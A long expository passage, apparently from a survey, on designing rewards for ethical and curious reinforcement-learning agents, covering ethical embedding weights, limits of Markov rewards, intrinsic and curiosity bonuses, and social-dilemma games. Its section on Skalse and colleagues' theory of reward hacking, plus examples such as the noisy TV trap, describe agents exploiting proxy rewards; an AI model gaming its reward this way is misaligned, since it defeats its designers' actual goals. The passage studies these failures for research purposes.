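In that table, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, whatever the other player does. In a single round, a penalty for defecting therefore has to exceed 1 point to make cooperating the better choice. An agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating, so it still defects if the penalty is 0.9, which leaves 3.1 for defecting, but cooperates if the penalty is 1.1, which leaves 2.9.

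The designer could instead add the other player's points, multiplied by a weight λ. Cooperating then costs the agent 1 point and brings in 3λ, so λ has to exceed 1/3. An agent that cares about the other player only a third as much as about itself is right at the threshold. (A penalty for unequal scores, or inequity aversion, works differently, because it gives no reason to cooperate with a defector.)

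If the same players meet repeatedly, the agent's own future points give it some reason to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating now brings 3 extra points in the next round, or 3γ after discounting, so a selfish agent cooperates once γ exceeds 1/3. Below that, the penalty only has to make up the rest of the 1 point the agent loses by cooperating, so it has to exceed 1 − 3γ. The weight on the other player's points has to exceed (1 − 3γ)/(3 − γ). The denominator includes γ because tit-for-tat loses a point when it cooperates in return, and the agent now counts that loss too.

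| Discount factor γ | Penalty for defecting must exceed | Weight on the other's points must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| above 1/3 | none needed | none needed |

Whether the agent needs a moral reward thus depends on how far ahead it looks and on whom it plays. If the other player always cooperates or always defects, the agent loses nothing in later rounds by defecting, so the penalty has to exceed 1 however far ahead the agent looks.

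A designer who doesn't know the opponent has to plan for these cases. But an agent with a penalty above 1 for every defection will also keep cooperating with a player who always defects, earning 0 points a round when defecting would earn it 1. Tennant and colleagues' penalty avoids this because it applies only if the opponent cooperated in the previous round.

### Computing a weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

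In larger environments, nobody can read the threshold off a payoff table. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes it, which Dargasz used for the bridge. The designer supplies two reward functions, one for the agent's own task and one for ethical conduct. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest task return among those with the best possible ethical score, then computes a weight at which this policy beats every other when the two rewards are added together. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review, describes this last step, called ethical embedding, as turning an environment with several objectives into one with a single objective. The designer can then train the agent with an ordinary learning algorithm.

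Some invented numbers for the delivery robot show how the calculation works. In this example, the moral score is the negative of the expected number of people pushed into the water.

| Policy | Delivery return | Moral score |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the bridge is clear | 0.8 | 0 |
| Squeeze past people slowly | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Walk straight across | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 |

Waiting and staying at the depot both have a perfect moral score, and waiting has the higher delivery return, so waiting is the policy to aim for. Walking straight across gains 0.2 in deliveries for a moral loss of 0.5. A weight above 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 is enough to make it worse than waiting. Squeezing past gains only 0.1, but its moral loss is also only 0.1, so the weight has to exceed 1. In general, λ has to exceed the largest value of this ratio among all the policies that fall short morally:

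(task return of the other policy − task return of the ethical policy) / moral loss of the other policy

A small wrong that brings a fairly large gain can require a much higher weight than a serious wrong, so the most harmful policy does not necessarily set the weight. A sufficient weight exists because a finite environment has a finite number of policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and one of these is always among the best. The ratio therefore has a largest value. The algorithm does not have to compare all the policies, since it can ignore those that would not be best at any weight.

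The guarantee requires a policy that fulfils every duty and a model of the environment good enough to calculate returns before training. The agent also has to learn the best policy for the combined reward, or come close enough. At a weight of 1.05, waiting returns 0.8 and squeezing past returns 0.795, so a learning algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the best return might settle on either. At a weight of 3, squeezing past returns only 0.6, so the same algorithm would choose waiting. A designer would therefore be wise to set the weight well above the minimum.

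Most importantly, the ethical reward has to measure the right thing. The theorem guarantees that the agent puts this reward ahead of its task, whatever the reward measures.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended the method to groups of agents. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the weight has to make the intended combination of policies an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. In this equilibrium, every agent puts a shared ethical objective before its own.

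In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to several values, including moral ones, in an order of priority that someone still has to choose. Their agent learned to act on safety, achievement (its own task) and comfort, and it behaved differently when they changed the order. They also measured how much computation the guarantee requires as the number of values grows.

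### Aims that no Markov reward can express

These methods assume that the designer's aim can be written as a reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. A Markov reward depends only on the present step (the state, the action and possibly the next state).

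One way to describe an aim is to say which policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues say that a reward captures such a set if every acceptable policy has the highest possible return and every other policy has less. They prove that some sets have no Markov reward that captures them. They prove the same for aims that rank policies from better to worse, and for aims that rank individual sequences of events.

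The paper's smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. The problem is easier to see in a moral version, which has the same structure but with the two actions swapped in one state. Suppose a robot meets two pedestrians, Ann and Ben, equally often whatever it does, and can give way to each of them or not. The designer requires only that it treat them alike, so giving way to both is acceptable, and so is giving way to neither.

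A Markov reward assigns four numbers here: one for giving way to Ann, one for not giving way to her, and the same two for Ben. The two acceptable policies, giving way to both people and giving way to neither, together use each number once. So do the two unacceptable policies, giving way only to Ann and giving way only to Ben. The two pairs therefore have the same total return. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, say 10, the returns of the unacceptable policies also add up to 20. Neither can exceed 10, so both must be 10. The reward cannot make equal treatment better than unequal treatment without also favouring either giving way or not giving way.

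The designer can solve this by adding a memory to the state. If the state records how the robot treated Ann, a reward can penalise the robot for treating Ben differently. Tennant and colleagues' penalty for betrayal works this way, because it requires the agent to know what its opponent did in the previous round. The designer can also use a reward machine, which tracks past events and changes the reward based on them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express this kind of preference, as can linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. But the same paper shows that linear temporal logic cannot express some preferences that Markov rewards can.

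Some aims become possible if the acceptable policies need not all be equally good. Suppose the robot must give way to at least one of the two. No Markov reward makes all three acceptable policies optimal without also making the fourth optimal. But if the robot gets 1 point for each person it gives way to, the acceptable policies score 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one scores 0. Giving way to both people now scores higher than giving way to one, which the designer did not ask for. Allowing unequal scores doesn't help with equal treatment, because the two totals are still the same.

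Another of Abel and colleagues' examples involves a state that the agent never reaches. The designer wants a particular action there, but policies that differ only in that state have identical returns under any reward, so no reward can favor the ones that take the action. This matters because people who want a machine to have good values usually care about what it would do in an emergency, even if none occurs in training, and the return does not measure that.

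For finite environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward matching the designer's aim or shows that none exists. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside specially constructed cases, although random sets of policies may not resemble people's actual aims.

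When a reward does exist, the algorithm can be useful. Abel and colleagues tested it in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. They asked for either of two policies that are extremely cautious near the fire. The agent quickly learned one of them with the reward the algorithm produced, but it learned slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

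They also prove that an aim may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. So a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be used in may be unable to write a suitable reward, even if one exists for each possible environment.

### Duties that admit no trade-off

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences have to be like for a Markov reward to express them. They consider preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. A suitable reward, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

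- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to say that they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when each is combined with the same chance of a third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
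- Temporal indifference: putting the same step before two histories can shrink the difference between them by a discount factor, but cannot reverse it.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions for representing preferences by a number. Alone, they give only a number for each whole history. The fifth allows this number to be split into rewards for single steps. Equal treatment of Ann and Ben violates the fifth condition, because giving way to Ben is better if the robot has just given way to Ann and worse if it hasn't.

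An absolute duty violates continuity. Let A be a fast delivery with nobody hurt, B a slow delivery with nobody hurt, and C a delivery in which the robot pushes someone into the river. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is just as good as B. But someone who thinks no delivery justifies any risk of pushing a person will rank every gamble with a chance of C below B, however small the chance.

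A limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose a town allows the robot a 5% chance of pushing someone per trip. A fast route with a 10% chance is forbidden, so the town prefers the slow, safe route. If a coin toss decides whether the robot makes the trip at all, the fast route's overall risk falls to 5%, which is allowed, and the town now prefers the fast route, even though the coin toss affects both routes equally. Bowling and colleagues construct a small environment in which maximising one reward subject to a limit on another violates both conditions.

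This bears on a dispute about whether a single reward number is enough. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents need separate rewards for separate objectives, and that building powerful agents around a single number risks unsafe and unethical behaviour. Bowling and colleagues stress that the reward hypothesis is about what goals are, while Silver and his co-authors make a claim about where intelligence comes from. The reward hypothesis is the relevant claim for moral duties.

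A list of rewards can express an absolute duty directly if the agent compares policies by their moral score first and uses deliveries only to break ties. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to preferences of this general kind, which are represented by several numbers instead of one. Bowling and colleagues also cite later work proving that lists of Markov rewards can express more aims than a single Markov reward can, but they note that the additional aims violate at least one of their own conditions.

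This is compatible with the proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a finite weight on a single number is enough to put ethics first, because they require less. Their weight only has to make the right policy the best one in one known environment, whereas Bowling and colleagues want the reward to order every possible gamble correctly. Suppose that hurrying gains the robot 0.1 points and carries some chance of pushing a person, with a penalty of λ points. If the chance is one in ten, a weight above 1 is enough to stop the robot from hurrying. If the chance is one in a thousand, the weight has to exceed 100, and if it is one in a million, 100,000. The required weight keeps growing as the chance shrinks, so no single weight is enough for every environment of this kind.

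So the critics are right that a single reward can't express an absolute duty in general, but it is less clear that designers should want one. Almost anything a robot does on a public path carries some tiny risk to people, so a robot that puts avoiding this risk strictly first would stay at the depot. A town that lets the robot out accepts some risk for deliveries, and once it has decided how much risk a delivery is worth, a single number can express that. The case for separate rewards is stronger if people can't say how much risk a delivery is worth, or don't agree.

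Even then, a list of rewards does not determine what an agent should do. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers agents that are unsure which ethical theory is correct, when the theories' rewards may have no common scale. One of its suggestions is to give each theory proportional influence over the decision instead of weighting its reward. The difficulty is with completeness, one of Bowling and colleagues' conditions. They mention justice and mercy as virtues that philosophers have considered incomparable.

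### When an approximate reward is safe to optimise

Designers rarely have the true reward, the one that captures what they really want, so they have to use a proxy that approximates it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when this can go wrong. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives a higher return to one and the true reward gives a higher return to the other. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

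Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner asks it to clean only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. If the owner asks for only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse. Roughly, leaving things out is safe only if everything left out matters no more in total than each single thing the proxy includes.

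Ignoring differences in importance is also safe in some cases but not others. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen, though together they are worth only 2.5. A list of duties that counts each violation equally could fail in the same way.

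These safe cases disappear if the robot may act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are considered, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A reward that doesn't distinguish between policies is useless for training, so the proxy effectively has to meet the first condition.

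The reason is that the ranking of random policies depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better. Suppose three outcomes are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3, which keeps their order. Compare getting the middle outcome for certain with an even chance of the worst or the best. The gamble is worth 1.5 under both rewards, which is more than the middle outcome's true value of 1 but less than its proxy score of 2. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy has to get the sizes of all the differences right, up to a common scale factor.

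Potential-based shaping passes this test because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. A moral reward with a slightly wrong weight generally fails it. If the right weight for pushing is 2 and the designer uses 1.9, a policy with a delivery return of 1 and 0.1 expected pushes scores 0.81 when it should score 0.8. A policy that never pushes and has a delivery return of 0.805 is better but scores lower. This pair makes the reward hackable even though the loss is only 0.005 points, because the definition ignores the size of the loss.

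Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we try to consider only policies that a good learning algorithm would actually produce, whether by keeping those that are nearly optimal under the proxy or those that are nearly deterministic. Both sets still contain a continuous range of random policies, which is all the proof requires.

The result changes for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them lead to different behaviour, every true reward has a nontrivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. In a finite environment, the policies that never act at random form such a set. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the reward ties the two policies, which doesn't contradict the true ranking.

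But the existence of a safe proxy does not mean that the designer's proxy is safe. Some true rewards also cannot be simplified by treating some policies as tied while keeping all other distinctions. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked without ties in 24 ways. Markov rewards can produce only 12 of these rankings. In each of those 12, the designer can tie exactly one pair of policies without making the whole reward trivial, and which pair depends on the ranking.

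A shield restricts the policies differently, by removing actions. The robot can still choose at random among the remaining actions, so the theorem also applies to the remaining policies. The shield is useful for excluding particular harms, but it doesn't make the proxy safe for everything else.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if it is regarded as a proxy for human values in general. They also say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training is unlikely to reach. For example, it counts a dishwashing robot's policy that solves climate change but scores badly by the proxy, though a robot is unlikely to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest future definitions that ignore small losses or take into account how likely training is to reach a given policy. A hackable reward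 is therefore not certain to be hacked, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often hacking happens. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before using it.

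## Experiments with rewards for play and curiosity

In experiments on play and curiosity, agents have often done better at a task when their reward was not simply the task score, even though Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any reward that differs from the true one can lead an agent to do worse by the true one. Because anyone can check the scores on these tasks, researchers can measure when an added reward helps and when it hinders.

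### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues distinguish the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, a score by which the designer judges the agent's whole life. The designer picks a learning algorithm, a set of environments and a set R of candidate reward functions. The agent then lives in these environments with each candidate in turn, and the designer keeps the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness:

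r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments and chance events.

One of the candidates is the fitness-based reward, which is just the fitness the agent gains as it acts. The best reward therefore can't do worse than this one, and whether it does better depends on the learner. An agent with unlimited time, full information and a perfect learning algorithm would gain nothing from any other reward. Real learners run out of time, miss information or plan with faulty models, and a reward for useful intermediate steps can make up for this. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that people who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if they cared only about how many they left, without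 separate desires for food and sex.

### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the framework in a simulated 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, and their positions are fixed during an agent's life but differ between lives. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. Food, when there is any, is in the closed boxes. After the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The food escapes when the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat immediately. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. After a meal, the agent is full for one step and then hungry again. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

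In one version, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and every closed box contains food throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps, with no food in the first half.

The candidate rewards could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of each box, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of them, with values between −1 and 1, and measured average fitness over 200 sampled environments. The table shows the best reward they found in each version, next to the best fitness-based reward, which depends only on whether the agent is hungry.

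| Situation | Food always: best | Food always: fitness-based | Food late: best | Food late: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
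| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is always available, the best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 points for a half-open box, even though the agent hasn't eaten yet. When food comes late, the best reward function never gives a hungry agent positive points. But it subtracts only 0.01 points for a half-open box instead of 0.05, so opening boxes is still the best thing the agent can do while there is no food.

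An agent with this reward spends the first half of its life playing with the boxes and learns how to reach and open them, so it is ready when food appears. The fitness-based reward subtracts 0.01 points for each step in the first half whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to go near the boxes. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes a similar idea in developmental robotics, where a robot starts with a period of learning for its own sake and uses the skills later.

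Agents with the best reward also ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average walk to the other box, so running back and forth brought more meals. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing rate to make this the better strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find a reward for play where play is useful, but it doesn't show how often play is useful.

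Part of the advantage came from the learning algorithm, which started with estimates of future reward close to zero. If every hungry step brings a small negative reward, the actions an agent has already tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries the others. Singh and colleagues suspect that this is why the best reward far outperformed fitness-based rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger. An agent that explored in some other way might have needed different reward values.

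Some other candidate rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time. These agents ate less, because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box. A designer who had measured only how often the boxes were open would have preferred these rewards.

### An agent that starves on a reward for eating

In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, the fitness-based reward did much worse. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. It plans with a model learned from experience, but the model makes predictions as if the bird's current observations contained everything relevant. As a result, it predicts food where the bird has eaten before.

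The candidate rewards combined eating with a reward for doing something the bird hadn't done recently:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step adds nothing, and repeating it after ten steps adds 0.9b.

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
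|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, and ate far less than one that moved at random. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating. This made the bird search the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong. Because the worm kept moving, the bird needed the novelty reward all its life. A potential-based reward could not have helped in this way, because it would have left the bird's best policy unchanged.

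### Rewards learned by gradient

Testing thousands of rewards one by one is practical in a tiny world, but not in a video game. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, developed a method that improves the intrinsic reward while the agent learns. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the extrinsic reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward.
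3. The algorithm calculates how a slightly different intrinsic reward would have changed this adjustment, and how that would have affected the extrinsic return. It then changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have raised the extrinsic return.

The third step uses the chain rule from calculus. If θ′ stands for the numbers that define the adjusted policy and η for those that define the intrinsic reward, then

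effect of η on extrinsic return = effect of θ′ on extrinsic return × effect of η on θ′

Agents with a learned intrinsic reward scored higher than agents rewarded only with the game score in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% in nine of them. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because Zheng and his co-authors tried several settings of the learned reward for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. They also chose games where the ordinary agent still had room to improve.

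A second test used five simulated walking robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, with no such tuning for each task. The learned reward helped four robots but made the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant, perform worse. In three of the five tasks, robots did about as well with the learned reward alone as with both rewards together. The algorithm had in effect turned the task reward into one that arrives at every step.

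*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler calculation. The designer lists events that might matter, such as picking up a weapon, and the algorithm learns how much intrinsic reward to give for each. It adjusts the intrinsic reward to reduce the angle between the direction in which that reward would change the policy and the direction in which the extrinsic reward would change it. Wang and colleagues report faster learning than with earlier methods.

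The 2018 method improves the reward during a single agent's training. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead trained a reward function over the lives of many agents. Each new agent started with a random policy and learned only from the intrinsic reward, so it inherited only the reward function from earlier agents. The reward function could depend on the agent's whole history, and the algorithm adjusted it to increase the task reward over the agent's whole life.

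In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of a life but moved between lives. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. Nobody had programmed this curiosity or the switch away from it. Two standard curiosity bonuses also made agents explore, but kept them from making full use of the goal once they had found it.

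In another test, the agent could collect three objects. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with the exact values fixed for each life. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C in separate episodes, and then keep returning to whichever was worth more. When Zheng and colleagues made A and C swap values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, so the agent's habit of returning to the same object had already weakened when the values changed.

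The learned reward could also train agents unlike those it was developed with, including agents whose movement controls were reversed and agents with a different learning algorithm. Policies from earlier agents worked better than the learned reward when nothing had changed, at least with one of the two transfer methods tested, but they did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what an agent should do, while a policy captures how to do it. These results are encouraging for giving different agents the same values, though the agents were tested in small grid worlds on tasks with a known score.

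### Curiosity bonuses and the noisy TV

Most curiosity rewards are formulas that people wrote for use in many tasks. The simplest are based on visit counts. An agent that has visited a place n times might get a bonus of 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A video game rarely shows exactly the same picture twice, so some programs group similar pictures and count visits to each group.

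Other bonuses use prediction error. A second neural network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent's bonus is the size of the error. Errors are larger in a new room than in a familiar one, so the agent has a reason to visit the new room until the network has learned to predict it. A related method, random network distillation, uses a fixed network with random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. Another network learns to reproduce these numbers, and its error, which is larger on unfamiliar observations, is the bonus.

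Prediction error is a poor measure of novelty when something is impossible to predict. Suppose a television in the maze shows random static. The network can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never fades and the agent can keep collecting it by watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Visit counts have the same weakness if the program treats each new pattern of static as a new place. One could instead reward improvement in prediction, which the static doesn't allow, but improvement is harder to measure than error.

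Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a similar trap in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. Their agent sees only a small area around itself and gets a point for every step it spends at a goal at the top of a map. A corridor at the bottom contains dots placed at random in each episode. The dots are irrelevant to the task, but their new positions keep producing a bonus under random network distillation. Agents with the bonus got less task reward on average than agents without it, because they spent time in the corridor instead of looking for the goal.

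### Keeping a bonus from displacing the task

A curiosity bonus can also distract an agent when nothing in its environment is random. Chen and colleagues compared agents with and without the random network distillation bonus on 61 Atari games. The bonus helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, but hurt in *James Bond*. Across all the games, they estimated the probability that an agent with the bonus would outscore one without it at 0.49.

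Chen and colleagues then searched for a better intrinsic weight λ on a selection of games, but no value was reliably best. The right weight for a game was also hard to guess. *James Bond* is supposed to need little exploration, but a large weight worked better than a small one.

They proposed a constraint instead of a fixed weight:

maximise extrinsic return + λ × intrinsic return, subject to: extrinsic return = the highest extrinsic return possible

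The agent may be curious only if this does not reduce its task reward. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so the method trains one policy on the task reward alone and a second, curious policy on the sum of the task and curiosity rewards. The algorithm gives the task reward more weight when the curious policy earns less of it than the other policy, and less weight when it earns more.

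In the map with the dots, the weight on the task fell at first, while the agent was exploring, and rose after it had found the goal. On the 61 Atari games, the new method had an estimated probability of 0.65 of outscoring an agent without a bonus, and 0.59 of outscoring a curious agent whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. One reason may be that games differ in when they require exploration. In *Carnival*, for example, the method gave curiosity more weight late in training, and the score jumped.

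The constraint made little difference in the games where curiosity already helped, and it improved results less consistently in preliminary tests with a different prediction-error bonus. The method can limit the harm from a bad bonus, but the agent still needs a good bonus to find what it would miss with the task reward alone.

### Curiosity in training language models

A common way to improve a language model's reasoning is to give it mathematics or programming problems and reward it if a program confirms that its final answer is correct. The model receives no reward for intermediate steps, so it must produce a whole chain of correct steps before it can learn from it. It also tends to settle early on a few ways of answering. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls exploration a central challenge in this kind of training. It treats curiosity and novelty rewards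 as one of five approaches; another is giving the model increasingly difficult problems.

The older bonuses are hard to transfer to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that simple counting does not suit such a large range of possible outputs, and that prediction-error methods need additional networks, which makes them complicated to use at scale. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried counting in *CDE*. They turned each answer into a list of numbers meant to summarise it, grouped the lists and counted the answers in each group. Most answers ended up in the same few groups, so the counts were little help in identifying new ones.

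Dai and colleagues instead measured how improbable an answer was according to the model itself:

surprise = −(average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word it wrote)

An answer whose words each had a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 0.69. (Strictly, the model writes in tokens, which can be parts of words.) On its own, this bonus would reward improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped it in proportion to the reward r for correctness:

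total reward = r + λ × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

The constant α scales the surprise, and κ sets the cap. With λ = 1 and κ = 2, for example, a wrong answer with a reward of −1 can get at most −0.5, however surprising it is.

They tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics problems. Without a bonus, the trained model averaged 48.2%. A bonus that kept its full weight throughout training also gave 48.2%. Lowering the weight steadily gave 48.7%, and lowering it along a smooth curve gave 49.7%. Using a strong bonus early in training and then removing it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%.

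These gains are modest, and Dai and colleagues chose the best schedule using the same problems they reported results on. Two of the four sets come from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and contain 30 problems each, so the gain of about 2.5 percentage points on each is less than one more problem solved.

As a useful side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. During ordinary training, the model gradually became equally confident in both. Confident answers earn a smaller bonus, so the model receives less reward for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

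Another of their bonuses used several value functions, each trained on a different sample of the model's answers. The bonus was larger when their estimates for an answer differed more. With a different training algorithm, using sixteen value functions raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while using two made almost no difference. The bonus shrank during training without a schedule, as the estimates for familiar kinds of answers converged.

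*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) similarly adds a capped bonus for the model's uncertainty about its next word, to encourage longer chains of reasoning, and reports substantial improvements. All these bonuses depend on checkable answers, because otherwise a surprising mistake would earn the same bonus as a surprising insight.

### Lessons for moral rewards

The example of the starving bird suggests that a penalty for harm alone may not be the best way to teach an agent to avoid harm. If the delivery robot rarely pushes anyone into the river during training, it rarely receives the penalty. With a small reward for slowing down near people, it could learn from almost every trip. But the robot might then seek out people to slow down for, much as some agents kept opening boxes without stopping to eat.

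A designer could look for this problem by counting deliveries and people pushed into the river, just as Singh and colleagues counted meals. But if a robot pushes someone in only once in 10,000 trips, the designer would need about 100,000 trips for each candidate reward to observe ten cases. Simulation makes the trips easier to run, but it only helps if the simulated people behave like people on a real bridge.

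Chen and colleagues' method is useful for moral rewards only if the moral score takes the place of the task score. In its original form, it would drop a moral reward that reduced deliveries, as would Gupta and colleagues' automatic weighting.

Bonuses that fade are an even poorer model for moral rewards. After a language model's bonus fades, the reward for correct answers preserves what the model has learned. But if a delivery robot's bonus for rescuing people faded, the reward for deliveries would not keep it rescuing them, so a moral reward has to last, as the bird's reward for novelty does.

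All these experiments also had an agreed score to check against. For a value like fairness, designers may disagree about what to count, and running more simulations would not settle which measure is right.

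## Experiments with social preferences in simulated groups

Most of the curiosity experiments involved one learner at a time, but testing a social preference, a reward that depends on how others fare, requires a group. Researchers have tested such rewards mainly in simple video games where, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by being selfish but all are worse off if everyone is selfish. Agents in these games have to learn which behavior counts as cooperation, because no single action does, and the benefits of cooperating arrive long after the sacrifices it requires.

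### Cleaning a river and sharing an orchard

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games that later studies have reused. In both, five players move around a small map for 1,000 steps and get 1 point for each apple they eat. A player can also fine another, which takes 1 point from the player who imposes the fine and 50 from the player who is fined.

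In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and players earn nothing for removing it. A player does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if everyone stays in the field, the apples stop growing.

In Harvest, the apples are there from the start, but players can deplete them by picking too fast. The chance that an apple grows back in an empty spot is 5% per step with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. Regrowth therefore takes 20 steps on average with three apples nearby and 200 with one. If players pick every apple in a patch, none grow back.

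Researchers call games like these sequential social dilemmas. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires that a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors, and that a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors. There must also be a temptation to defect, either when most others defect (fear) or when most others cooperate (greed). The prisoner's dilemma has both temptations. Nobody can calculate the payoffs in Cleanup and Harvest from the rules, so Hughes and colleagues measured them by training some agents that were forced to cooperate and others that were forced to defect. In Harvest, for example, they made agents cooperate by stopping them from picking apples where few were left. Both games met the definition.

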